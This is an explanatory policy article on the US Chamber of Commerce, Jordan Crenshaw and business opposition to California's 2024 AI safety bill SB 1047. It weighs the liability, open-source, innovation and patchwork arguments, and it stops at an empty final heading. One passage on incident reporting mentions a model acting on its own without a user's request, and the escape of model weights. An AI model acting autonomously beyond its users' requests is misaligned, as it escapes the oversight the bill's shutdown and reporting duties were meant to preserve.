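# Jordan Crenshaw, the US Chamber of Commerce and business opposition to California's SB 1047

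## The bill, the US Chamber of Commerce and the coalition against it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wanted the companies that train these models to guard against a short list of catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Office of the Governor of California, 2024).

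Business groups did much of the organised lobbying against the bill. The US Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby in Washington, asked Newsom to veto it. The head of its Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), where Jordan Crenshaw leads the policy team, signed the request. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a separate state organisation that led its own coalition, also asked for a veto. Many of the opponents' objections depend on details of the bill's wording, which changed a good deal between February and August.

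### What the final text required

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the duties applied to a "covered model", one whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer estimated the cost. The smallest "computing cluster" under the bill's definition could perform 10^20 operations a second, and would need about eleven and a half days at full capacity to reach the 10^26 threshold.

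The bill would also have covered some models made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data to change its weights (the numerical parameters that shape its output). A fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds by regulation, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

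What developers had to guard against was "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, where a human who did the same would be committing a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
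- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

In each case the model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook; harm done by other software to which the model had made no material contribution; and harm unconnected with the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model. The fourth kind of harm is the least clearly defined, since the text gives no examples of what is "comparable" and would have left that to the courts.

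Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to fully shut down the copies it controlled, and implement a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed them. It also had to explain how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and how those tests dealt with later changes to the model, including fine-tuning. Senior staff were responsible for compliance. The developer had to review the protocol every year and publish a copy, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential material, and the state Attorney General could ask for the full version.

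Under the bill, developers would have chosen their own tests after considering industry practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The legal standard was reasonable care, which requires a developer to act as a careful one would but not to guarantee that no harm will occur.

Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, keep records of the tests detailed enough for third parties to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

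Other duties lasted as long as the model stayed in use. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. From 1 January 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. It also had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The theft or escape of a model's weights counted as an incident, as did a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

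Under the bill, developers could not prevent employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. This protection was broader than the rest of the bill. It also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks, and it applied even if the dangerous model was too small to be covered and the employer had broken no law. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

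The bill would also have allowed the Attorney General to seek penalties in court and required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers. It included a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which depended on money from a later budget.

### From February to the final votes

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee on 2 April and the full Senate on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the 18 June hearing, described the requirements as "not onerous" and criticized the "misconception" around them. But it also noted that enforcement, whistleblower protection and some of the terminology still needed work.

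The largest round of changes came on 15 August, in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Wiener gave up the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have supervised developers, and the penalty of perjury for false statements. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance", which critics had read as a demand for something close to a promise, with "reasonable care". They added a $10 million floor for fine-tuned models to keep smaller firms outside the bill's scope.

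| Point | Version before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June | Final text from the California Legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models, no division |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million |
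| Outside audits | From 2028, with a certificate from an accredited auditor | Every year from 2026 |
| Incident reports | To the Frontier Model Division | To the Attorney General |

Most of these changes favoured developers, but the audit date moved two years earlier. The changes did not win over the members of Congress from California who had objected to the bill. In a letter of 19 August to the Assembly's Speaker, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added "flexibility and clarity" but wrote that substantial problems remained in the bill's basic design.

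The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. Because the Assembly had amended it, the Senate had to vote again, and it approved the amended version on 29 August by 30 to 9. The bill had lost support in the Senate since May, even though its author had narrowed it. The summer's lobbying is the most likely reason, although the vote totals alone don't prove it. Newsom then had until 30 September to act, according to Andrews in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

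### Three chambers, and Crenshaw's place in one of them

Three organisations with "chamber" in their names opposed SB 1047. The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses in all industries nationwide. CalChamber does the same within California, and it led the main state coalition against the bill. The Chamber of Progress, which is not a chamber of commerce in the usual sense, introduced itself as "a tech industry association" in a letter of 11 March 2024 to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Chamber of Progress, 2024), and The Verge described it as a coalition that represents Amazon, Meta and Google.

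They also came out against the bill at different times. The Chamber of Progress was on record against it in March. CalChamber (2024) was calling the requirements "confusing and infeasible" by 3 April, when the bill had just left its first major committee. The leading opponents named by the Assembly committee's staff in June were CalChamber, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, a network of technology companies. The US Chamber sent its letter to Newsom in late August.

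The US Chamber of Commerce's staff profile, *Jordan Crenshaw*, lists Crenshaw as senior vice president at C_TEC, in charge of the policy team's day-to-day operations. Crenshaw also manages the Chamber's privacy working group, in which nearly 300 companies and trade associations develop principles and model legislation on data privacy. Crenshaw, a lawyer by training, previously ran the Chamber's committee on telecommunications and e-commerce policy.

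Crenshaw represented the US Chamber on AI risk before SB 1047. On 29 September 2022, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Trustworthy AI* (2022), the hearing record, lists Crenshaw, then a vice president of C_TEC, as a witness alongside Elham Tabassi of NIST. Crenshaw's written statement, *Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw* (2022), describes C_TEC's purpose as promoting technology's role in the economy and arguing for "rational policy solutions" that help growth. The testimony came more than sixteen months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so it doesn't show Crenshaw's view of the bill.

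A search of 2024 press coverage found no remark by Crenshaw on SB 1047, though one may exist from a panel or in a trade newsletter. The US Chamber stated its position on the bill in a letter that someone else signed.

### The letter of 22 August

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Newsom on 22 August, a week after the main amendments and six days before the Assembly vote. Tom Quaadman, executive vice president of C_TEC, is the only signatory, and the letter doesn't mention Crenshaw. Crenshaw's job makes it plausible that he helped draft the letter, but nothing published confirms this, so it can be attributed only to the Chamber and Quaadman.

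The US Chamber opposed the bill "as drafted" and urged Newsom to veto it if the legislature passed it in that form. It accepted that there is "an important and appropriate role for government regulation of AI" in reducing the technology's risks, but argued that the bill's requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work. It was especially concerned about the effect on open-source models (models whose weights anyone can download, run and modify) and on the small firms that build on them.

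The US Chamber's letter was brief and general. It did not refer to any section of the bill or mention the thresholds, the definition of critical harm, the safety protocol or the amendments made the week before, so it does not show which clauses of the final bill troubled the Chamber. For support, the Chamber cited concerns about the bill's "vast scope" from two California members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, but its footnotes point to a Lofgren letter of 7 August and a Khanna statement of 13 August, both older than the amendments. This lapse matters less than it might have, since the letter from the House Science Committee Democrats shows that members of Congress still objected after the amendments.

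### Who else opposed the bill

The broadest business coalition formed around CalChamber (2024), which wrote to Newsom on 6 September on behalf of 14 organisations, itself included, to ask for a veto. The members included TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Los Angeles and San Diego chambers of commerce, and a few groups far from the AI industry, such as the California Land Title Association. The letter is much more specific than the US Chamber's. CalChamber criticised the bill's provisions on liability, customer checks and shutdown, as well as its vague definitions, and dismissed the amendments as changes "at the edges".

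A different alliance of eight groups had written in the last week of August to urge a veto. It included the Chamber of Progress, the technology trade group NetChoice (2024), and two think tanks that favour light regulation, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom. Engine, which speaks for startups, and the Bay Area Council, a regional business group, also signed. The signatories described themselves as coming from "across the ideological spectrum", while the Chamber of Progress' press release of 28 August, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), called them "tech and business organizations". They granted that the bill's supporters had accepted amendments in good faith, but they objected to regulating the development of models at all, when the state could regulate misuse.

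The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and the Consumer Technology Association, both national trade associations, sent a third joint letter on 30 August, the day after the final vote. They wanted federal coordination to remain the "backbone" of AI safety policy.

Twenty-three organisations signed the three joint letters, counting the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which signed two, only once. The US Chamber signed none of them and wrote alone on SB 1047, so descriptions of it as a member of the CalChamber coalition are wrong, however similar their positions were.

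The National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2024), sent its own letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August, before the main amendments, and also signed CalChamber's letter a month later. Parts of the August letter were already out of date. It attacked a requirement to rule out any "hazardous capability" and placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, but the version before the Assembly committee in June had already based the duties on critical harm and put the division in the Government Operations Agency. The letter's warning about imprisonment for false statements was current when it was sent but became obsolete nine days later.

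OpenAI was the most visible opponent among the AI companies. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow progress and that regulation should come from the federal government, The Verge reported. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) named Meta and OpenAI among the bill's industry opponents. Google thanked Newsom after the veto. The Chamber of Progress also represented Google and Meta, so the companies' and associations' objections were not wholly independent.

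### Who supported it

Three advocacy organisations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern deep learning, publicly backed it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, Fortune's Brice (2024) reported that more than a hundred Hollywood figures joined them in the last week before the veto. Brice also cited a YouGov poll in which nearly 80% of voters nationally favoured the bill, though answers about legislation few people have read depend heavily on how the pollster describes it.

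Businesses were less united against the bill than the veto letters suggest. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, another staff analysis, recorded support from "a host of tech companies" and labour organisations. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok chatbot and competes with OpenAI, called the decision a "tough call" but supported the bill.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pressed for changes to the bill over the summer, and Brice credits it with a large part in the amendments. After Wiener made them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent Newsom a letter, quoted by The Verge, that listed the bill's advantages and drawbacks and judged that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Brice reported that Anthropic declined to explicitly support or oppose the final bill, and told Newsom only that California should have some framework for regulating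 AI while Congress had none.

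## The arguments about liability and open-source models

The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition made the fullest case about liability, in a *Floor Alert* of 23 August that urged legislators to vote no and in CalChamber's veto request of 6 September. The coalition argued that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models, and would be liable for harm from models that other people built on theirs, even if they had no part in the work. It concluded that the bill would end the open release of large models, because a company that publishes a model's weights can't control what strangers do with them.

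The coalition gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that the original developer had left out. It said the developer would have to answer for that person's conduct "years, if not decades, down the line".

CalChamber also compared developers to engine designers. It asked Newsom to imagine a law requiring anyone who designs an engine above a certain horsepower to guarantee that nobody will ever build it into an unreasonably dangerous car or other product. The designer would be "automatically liable" for any harm, even if the engine had no defect and the designer had no role in the finished product.

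### Reasonable care instead of a guarantee

The 3 July version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". No version from that summer required a guarantee. Critics still claimed that the bill made developers prove their models were safe, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) documented.

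The final text from the California Legislature used the standard of reasonable care and listed four considerations for judging it:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

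These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have helped a developer in court without assuring it of a win.

Elsewhere in its letter, CalChamber acknowledged that the standard was reasonable care, but asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the chance of a critical harm. Release could still be reasonable, since a developer can take reasonable care without eliminating every risk, but the bill didn't settle how much risk could remain.

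The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm was closer to the coalition's description, because it did not mention reasonable care. A developer that worked carefully but misjudged the risk might therefore have broken the law. The word "unreasonable" still left room for judgement. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which is sympathetic to the bill, defined an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable.

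### Enforcement and penalties

Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking the bill's safety rules. The bill gave injured people no new right to sue over such violations, but they kept their existing rights, including the right to sue for negligence.

From 2026, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for any later one. The July version of the bill had allowed penalties for violations that harmed nobody. Calvin, a policy lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, presented the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as an answer to fears of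 premature enforcement.

Brookings went further and wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent, which overstates the change. Penalties required harm or an imminent risk, but the harm did not have to be "critical". The Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction before anyone was hurt.

The percentage caps did not apply to damages. The Attorney General could also have recovered monetary damages, punitive damages and legal costs. These could have far exceeded the penalties, because property damage from a cyberattack or an autonomous model counted as a critical harm only if it reached $500 million. The coalition was right that a developer could lose a great deal of money, but the developer would have been liable only if it had violated the bill.

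### Harm from models that other people modify

The coalition had a better case on modified models. The bill extended a developer's duties to "covered model derivatives", its term for copies and some modified versions of a covered model, including those outside the developer's control. The developer would therefore have had to take reasonable care over what other people might do with the weights.

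However, CalChamber was wrong to say that developers would be liable for "any potential harm" regardless of what third parties did, since the bill excluded harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin gave the example of an attacker who modifies a safe model but could just as easily have made a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable, because its model had made no real difference. In the coalition's example of weapons data, a court would have had to decide how much the original model contributed, and whether the developer had tested for that kind of modification and taken sensible precautions.

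The engine comparison therefore describes a much harsher law than SB 1047, though it draws on a fair intuition that the maker of a sound part should not be liable for someone else's dangerous product. A closer comparison would be a law requiring the builders of the most powerful engines to check whether someone could turn one into a weapon of mass casualties, take reasonable precautions, and answer in court if they had not. The engine comparison also leaves out that precautions before release matter more for open-source models, because nobody can recall copied weights the way a manufacturer can recall an engine.

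### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with computing power worth $200 million and publishes the weights. A third party then fine-tunes a copy for weapons work. In one case the fine-tuning costs $1 million, and in the other it costs $12 million and takes more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

If the third party spends $1 million, it does not become a developer under the bill, although other laws on weapons still apply to it. The original company remains the only developer and faces a penalty of up to $20 million, or $60 million for a later violation, if its failure to take reasonable care led to the harm.

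The $12 million run creates a new covered model, and the third party is its developer. The bill based the caps on the computing power "used to train the covered model", but didn't specify whether this included the original company's training run. The third party's caps are $1.2 million and $3.6 million if only the fine-tuning counts, or $21.2 million and $63.6 million if both runs count.

| Cost of fine-tuning | Developer of the modified model | Caps for the original company | Caps for the third party |
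|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Original company | $20 million, then $60 million | None |
| $12 million, with more than 3 × 10^25 operations | Third party | $20 million, then $60 million, if its own violation led to the harm | $1.2 million, then $3.6 million; or $21.2 million, then $63.6 million |

Even in the $12 million case, the original company might not escape liability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that a model with this much fine-tuning becomes the fine-tuner's responsibility "rather than yours". That is mostly right, but the original company's safety protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model capable of critical harm.

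An earlier draft set the dividing line much higher. Mowshowitz reported in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that responsibility passed to the fine-tuner only if fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the computing power used for the original training. If computing prices stayed the same, that would be $50 million in this example, so the original company would have remained responsible in both cases.

### A probable drafting error

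The answer for the $1 million case fits the bill's apparent purpose better than its wording. In the final text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition leaves out copies fine-tuned for less, and they don't fit the other categories of derivative unless someone has also combined them with other software.

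The California Legislature's July version set no minimum cost in its definition of a derivative. When Wiener added the $10 million minimum for covered models in August, the same words also went into that definition, so the original developer was no longer responsible for cheap fine-tuning. This was probably a mistake, since Calvin's account of the amendments includes no such exemption.

Lawyers who summarised the bill don't seem to have noticed. In July, before the change, Foley & Lardner (2024) correctly described derivatives as including copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. Pillsbury later treated any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative. Covington wrote on its blog, Inside Global Tech, that fine-tuned derivatives needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million, which is the test for a new covered model. Neither Pillsbury nor Covington called the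 clause a drafting slip, and no other lawyer appears to have done so in print.

The gap applied to the kind of fine-tuning that worried the coalition. Brookings reported that determined people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. But the original developer could not have relied on the gap, because critical harm also included harm that the original covered model had materially enabled. A court might also have decided that a cheaply modified copy was still a covered model, since its original training had passed both thresholds.

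### Phishing and customer checks

CalChamber gave two more examples of overreach that don't match the bill's final text. It claimed that the definition of critical harm was broad enough to include "automated phishing campaigns", in which software sends fraudulent messages to trick people out of passwords or money. The bill did not mention phishing. A phishing campaign could have qualified if a model ran it with little human oversight and caused at least $500 million of damage, or if it was part of an equally destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Ordinary phishing campaigns do far less damage than that.

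The coalition also quoted the bill as requiring operators of large computing clusters to predict whether a customer "intends to utilize the computing cluster to deploy a covered model". The final text said "train" instead of "deploy". An earlier draft used "deploy", but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was already working with "train" in June. The coalition probably copied the old wording. Foley & Lardner and the sympathetic *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* made the same mistake. "Deploy" makes the check sound broader than it was, because many businesses might run a very large model but few could train one.

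The coalition's privacy objection had more substance. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to record the customer's identity, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and to keep records for seven years. A corporate customer could, however, give company contact details instead of an individual's. The operator also had to be able to shut down the customer's models. Breaking these rules carried a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. CalChamber warned that customers would leave American cloud providers, but gave no evidence.

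### The US Chamber's case for open models

In its August letter to Newsom, the US Chamber of Commerce warned that the requirements would be "perhaps impossible to comply with given the dynamic nature of open-source AI", and that the bill would deter small firms from using open models to compete with larger companies. It did not make the broader claims that developers would have to offer guarantees or would be automatically liable.

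The letter did not identify the requirement that might be impossible. It can't have applied to most small firms, because a business that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no developer duties. Calvin pointed out that no government agency could change that threshold. The bill could have affected these firms only indirectly, by making large companies less willing to publish weights.

The final bill required a developer to be able to shut down only its own training runs and the copies it controlled. That limit addressed the most obvious objection for open-source models, that nobody can switch off a model thousands of strangers have downloaded. The wording was less clear in June, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source users that their downloads would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The definition of shutdown in the committee's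 analysis covered "a covered model" and did not specify who controlled it. Wiener's August amendments added the limit to copies the developer controlled, a week before the US Chamber's letter.

Testing is a better candidate, because the safety protocol had to cover later modifications and people constantly modify open models. That makes testing difficult, but a duty of reasonable care does not require a developer to test every possible change.

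To make its broader case, the letter quoted comments that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had sent on 27 March to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that was studying models with public weights. Michael Richards, a senior director at C_TEC who signed the comments, argued that open-source technology helps developers innovate in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, and that access to weights improves safety because outsiders can find and fix flaws. He wrote that policy should rest on "sound science" and consider marginal risk, the danger that open models add to what already exists.

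SB 1047 partly adopted that idea in what it excluded from critical harm, such as harm from publicly accessible information. Richards also accepted that there can be "valid reasons" for not releasing some weights, which the US Chamber left out of its letter to Newsom.

The US Chamber had similar objections to federal guidance. On 9 September, in comments again signed by Richards, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told NIST that its draft guidelines on misuse placed "unrealistic responsibilities" on the developers of large models and could limit access to open ones. It wanted NIST to clarify the responsibilities of everyone involved, including those who fine-tune a model. This suggests that the US Chamber objected partly to making the original developer responsible at all, whether a state or the federal government did it.

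### Li's case for open research

Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher who co-directs Stanford University's Human-Centered AI Institute, made a similar argument on behalf of universities. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Kohler (2024) summarised her view that SB 1047 would "shackle open-source development". She argued that programmers would not build on a model that its developer might have to shut down, and that the damage would be worst in academic and public research, at a time when private companies already dominate the field. Kohler noted that Li was reportedly developing an AI startup.

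The shutdown part of this argument was plausible when Li made it because, as Brookings noted, the wording was still ambiguous. Under the final text, if a developer had to shut down its own copies of a model, a researcher could still have run a downloaded copy on a university's computers.

Wiener replied that the bill supported open models while encouraging safety work before release. According to Kohler, Wiener cited as evidence the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the amendments that limited key requirements to models under the developer's control. Yoshua Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation". He accepted that open models have benefits but argued that they also carry a risk of irreversible harm.

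These replies do not fully answer Li's worry about research. Few universities can afford to train a model of this size, so researchers who want to study one depend on a company to publish its weights. If the duty of care made companies more cautious about publishing weights, researchers would lose access even though the bill placed no duties on them. Mowshowitz conceded that this could happen but expected the effect to be small, because most academic work does not use the largest models.

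### Objections that remained after the amendments

The two sides disagreed less about whether the bill would limit open release than about whether that would be bad. Brookings accepted that a jury might find it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions, but added that existing negligence law might lead to the same result. Mowshowitz also accepted that the bill could prevent some releases, and thought it should, because a company that cannot publish a model's weights while taking reasonable care should not publish them. The coalition considered the loss of such models a serious harm in itself. The bill never took effect, so nobody knows how many releases it would have stopped.

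Uncertainty about the standard was a fair objection. Andrews reported that Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which develop or distribute open-source software, told Wiener the bill's definitions were still vague. Supporters answered that courts have applied reasonable care for centuries, and Mowshowitz argued that the alternatives, liability for every harm regardless of care or a rigid government checklist, were worse. That is a good defence of the standard in general, but courts had no cases on the release of powerful AI models, so the first developers to be sued would have had little to guide them. The comparison with other developers' protocols might also have counted against open models, since a company that keeps its weights private can add safeguards later.

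The same difference makes later modifications harder to deal with. If a new fine-tuning technique made a published model dangerous three years after its release, the developer could revise its protocol but could not fix the copies already in circulation. A court would presumably have judged the release by what a careful developer could have known at the time. But the bill did not state this explicitly, and a company's lawyers might well have advised it not to take the risk.

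Neither chamber's letter mentioned the clause on contracts, which may have been one of the more serious problems for open-source developers. The clause voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill or shifted it to someone in return for access to the developer's products. A company that published its weights could not have used the licence to pass the cost of a violation on to the people who modified them. The rule also applied to companies that sold access to private models, but they could monitor their customers and cut them off. Developers could probably still have bought insurance, since an insurer does not take on liability in exchange for access to the model.

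Supporters backed the rule because, if a licence could remove liability, a developer could meet its obligations with a few lines of text. Bengio made a related argument, quoted by Kohler, that developers could not deal with the risks of open models through "a trivial box-checking exercise", such as banning illegal activity in the terms of service.

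## The arguments about innovation and a patchwork of state laws

The business groups also expected SB 1047 to hurt companies that would never train a large model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made this claim in its letter to Newsom, along with claims that the bill was premature and duplicated federal work. CalChamber made the same three claims at greater length.

The claims that the bill was premature, duplicative and costly need different evidence, because a law can come too early without duplicating anything, and can duplicate federal rules without costing anyone much. The first two claims are also in tension. If the federal government was already dealing with these risks, it wasn't too early to deal with them, although it may have been too early for binding rules.

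### Prematurity

CalChamber objected that the bill regulated "a technology that does not yet exist" and addressed threats that did not look imminent. The coalition offered instead to support a state executive order, or a bill the following year, perhaps building on new federal standards. The US Chamber urged Newsom not to let California "rush through" the bill.

The case for waiting was reasonable, because methods for testing models for catastrophic risks were immature in 2024 and a law that locked in the wrong tests could have done harm. SB 1047 avoided much of this problem by letting developers choose their own tests and a state agency update the computing thresholds.

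The US Chamber had already used the argument in May 2024 against Colorado's SB 205, a bill on discrimination by AI systems. When it asked Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill, it complained that legislators had rushed it through without first looking for gaps in existing law (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). This complaint fits Colorado better than California. Polis signed SB 205 only 37 days after its introduction, and its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, later called it "pretty aggressive" and himself "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, 2026). California's legislature worked on SB 1047 for almost seven months and amended it heavily.

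### The federal work in question

CalChamber argued that the federal government was already acting, citing President Biden's executive order on AI, the voluntary safety commitments AI companies had made to the White House, and standards NIST's US AI Safety Institute had just released.

The executive order overlapped most with SB 1047, and the bill would have duplicated some federal reporting and testing. The order required companies to report to the federal government when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as the bill's, and to share the results of their safety tests. But neither the order, the commitments nor the institute's guidance made developers legally responsible for taking reasonable care or required them to be able to shut a model down, which were the bill's central duties.

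Even this overlap did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than four months after Newsom's veto. The companies' commitments had never been enforceable. The Commerce Department kept the institute but dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The coalition could not have known who would win the 2024 election, but it saw the risk. CalChamber asked Newsom not to let the "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections" push California into hasty policy, since the state could still act the next year. That was a fair point about timing, but in making it CalChamber also admitted that the federal work might not survive. That work was therefore a weak reason to call a state law redundant.

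In late November 2026, Congress was still considering whether to adopt a single national rulebook for AI, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had signed CalChamber's letter, was still lobbying for one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Effects on smaller companies

To show Newsom what was at stake, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI would contribute $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. It also cited its own research, which found that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI to become more profitable and that 60 percent of small businesses believed AI would help them.

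These figures measure the value and use of AI, but the US Chamber did not estimate how much SB 1047 would have reduced either. A loss of one thousandth of the value in McKinsey's estimate would have been $2.6 billion to $4.4 billion a year, but the letter gave no basis for that fraction or any other. CalChamber said the bill would cost the state "tens of millions of dollars" in future tax revenue, but did not show how it reached that figure.

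The argument about smaller companies rests on their reliance on a few big developers. Most small firms build products on those developers' models, which they download or pay to use, instead of training large models themselves. If SB 1047 had led the developers to delay, withhold or charge more for their best models, small firms would have suffered even though the bill placed no duties on them. A startup that competes by being first to use each new model would have had the most to lose.

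Supporters replied that the bill's cost thresholds exempted small developers. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the downstream argument, because people who make that argument already accept that small firms had no duties under the bill.

A better reply is that compliance might have added little to a developer's costs. The developer of a covered model would already have spent more than $100 million on computing power. A hypothetical $5 million compliance bill would add less than 5 percent to the cost of training, and the developer could spread that expense over all its customers. A delayed or cancelled release would hurt small firms more than their share of that expense. The bill prohibited release only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but cautious developers might have withheld models more often than the bill required, and neither side estimated how often.

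CalChamber also criticised the bill for defining covered models by computing power and cost instead of capability, warning that cheaper models could still cause critical harms "unchecked". This weakened its case, because a capability test might have covered those models but would also have covered some of the smaller developers the coalition wanted to protect.

### Foreign competitors

CalChamber warned that SB 1047 would weaken California's position and let other countries "dominate the future of AI". It noted that 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state, and argued that the bill would stop them from building defences against dangerous models developed elsewhere.

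By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, although they remained some months behind the strongest American models, which were closed. SB 1047 can't have caused China's lead in open models, because the bill never took effect.

The coalition may still have been right about the bill's effects. If SB 1047 had discouraged American companies from publishing weights, businesses that wanted a downloadable model would have had even more reason to choose a Chinese one. The warning is less convincing for closed models, because American companies kept their lead in those and the bill would have interfered less with their release.

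### Crenshaw's argument about the strictest state

Jordan Crenshaw made the patchwork argument in an article of 18 November 2025, written with Michael Richards, who had signed the US Chamber's 2024 comments on open models. The article did not mention SB 1047. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) argued that companies operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws", wherever they are headquartered. State legislators had introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills that year. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that without a federal law, the growing patchwork would hold back businesses and American leadership in technology.

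How much a strict state law affects business outside the state depends on what it regulates. An employer can follow Colorado's rules on AI in hiring for jobs there and use a different procedure in Texas, but a developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so safety tests that one state requires before release apply to the model used in every state. Crenshaw's argument applies more strongly to a law like SB 1047 than to the Colorado law that the article mostly discussed.

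The argument also combines two complaints. One is that national companies will all follow the strictest state, so legislators whom most Americans did not elect will set one demanding standard for the country. The other is that states will require different notices, deadlines and definitions, so no state will be the strictest and companies will have to comply with many standards at once. Only the second complaint describes a patchwork, but a federal law would solve both problems. A weak federal law would also remove protections that some states had chosen.

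The figure of 1,100 bills overstates the problem, since most bills never become law. Crenshaw and Richards used *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) for their economic estimates. In August 2025, that study counted only four states with a broad AI law, although more than 40 had laws on specific topics such as deepfakes. It also described other ways companies could respond to a strict state: making a separate version of a product for it or no longer selling there.

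### From Colorado to the nation

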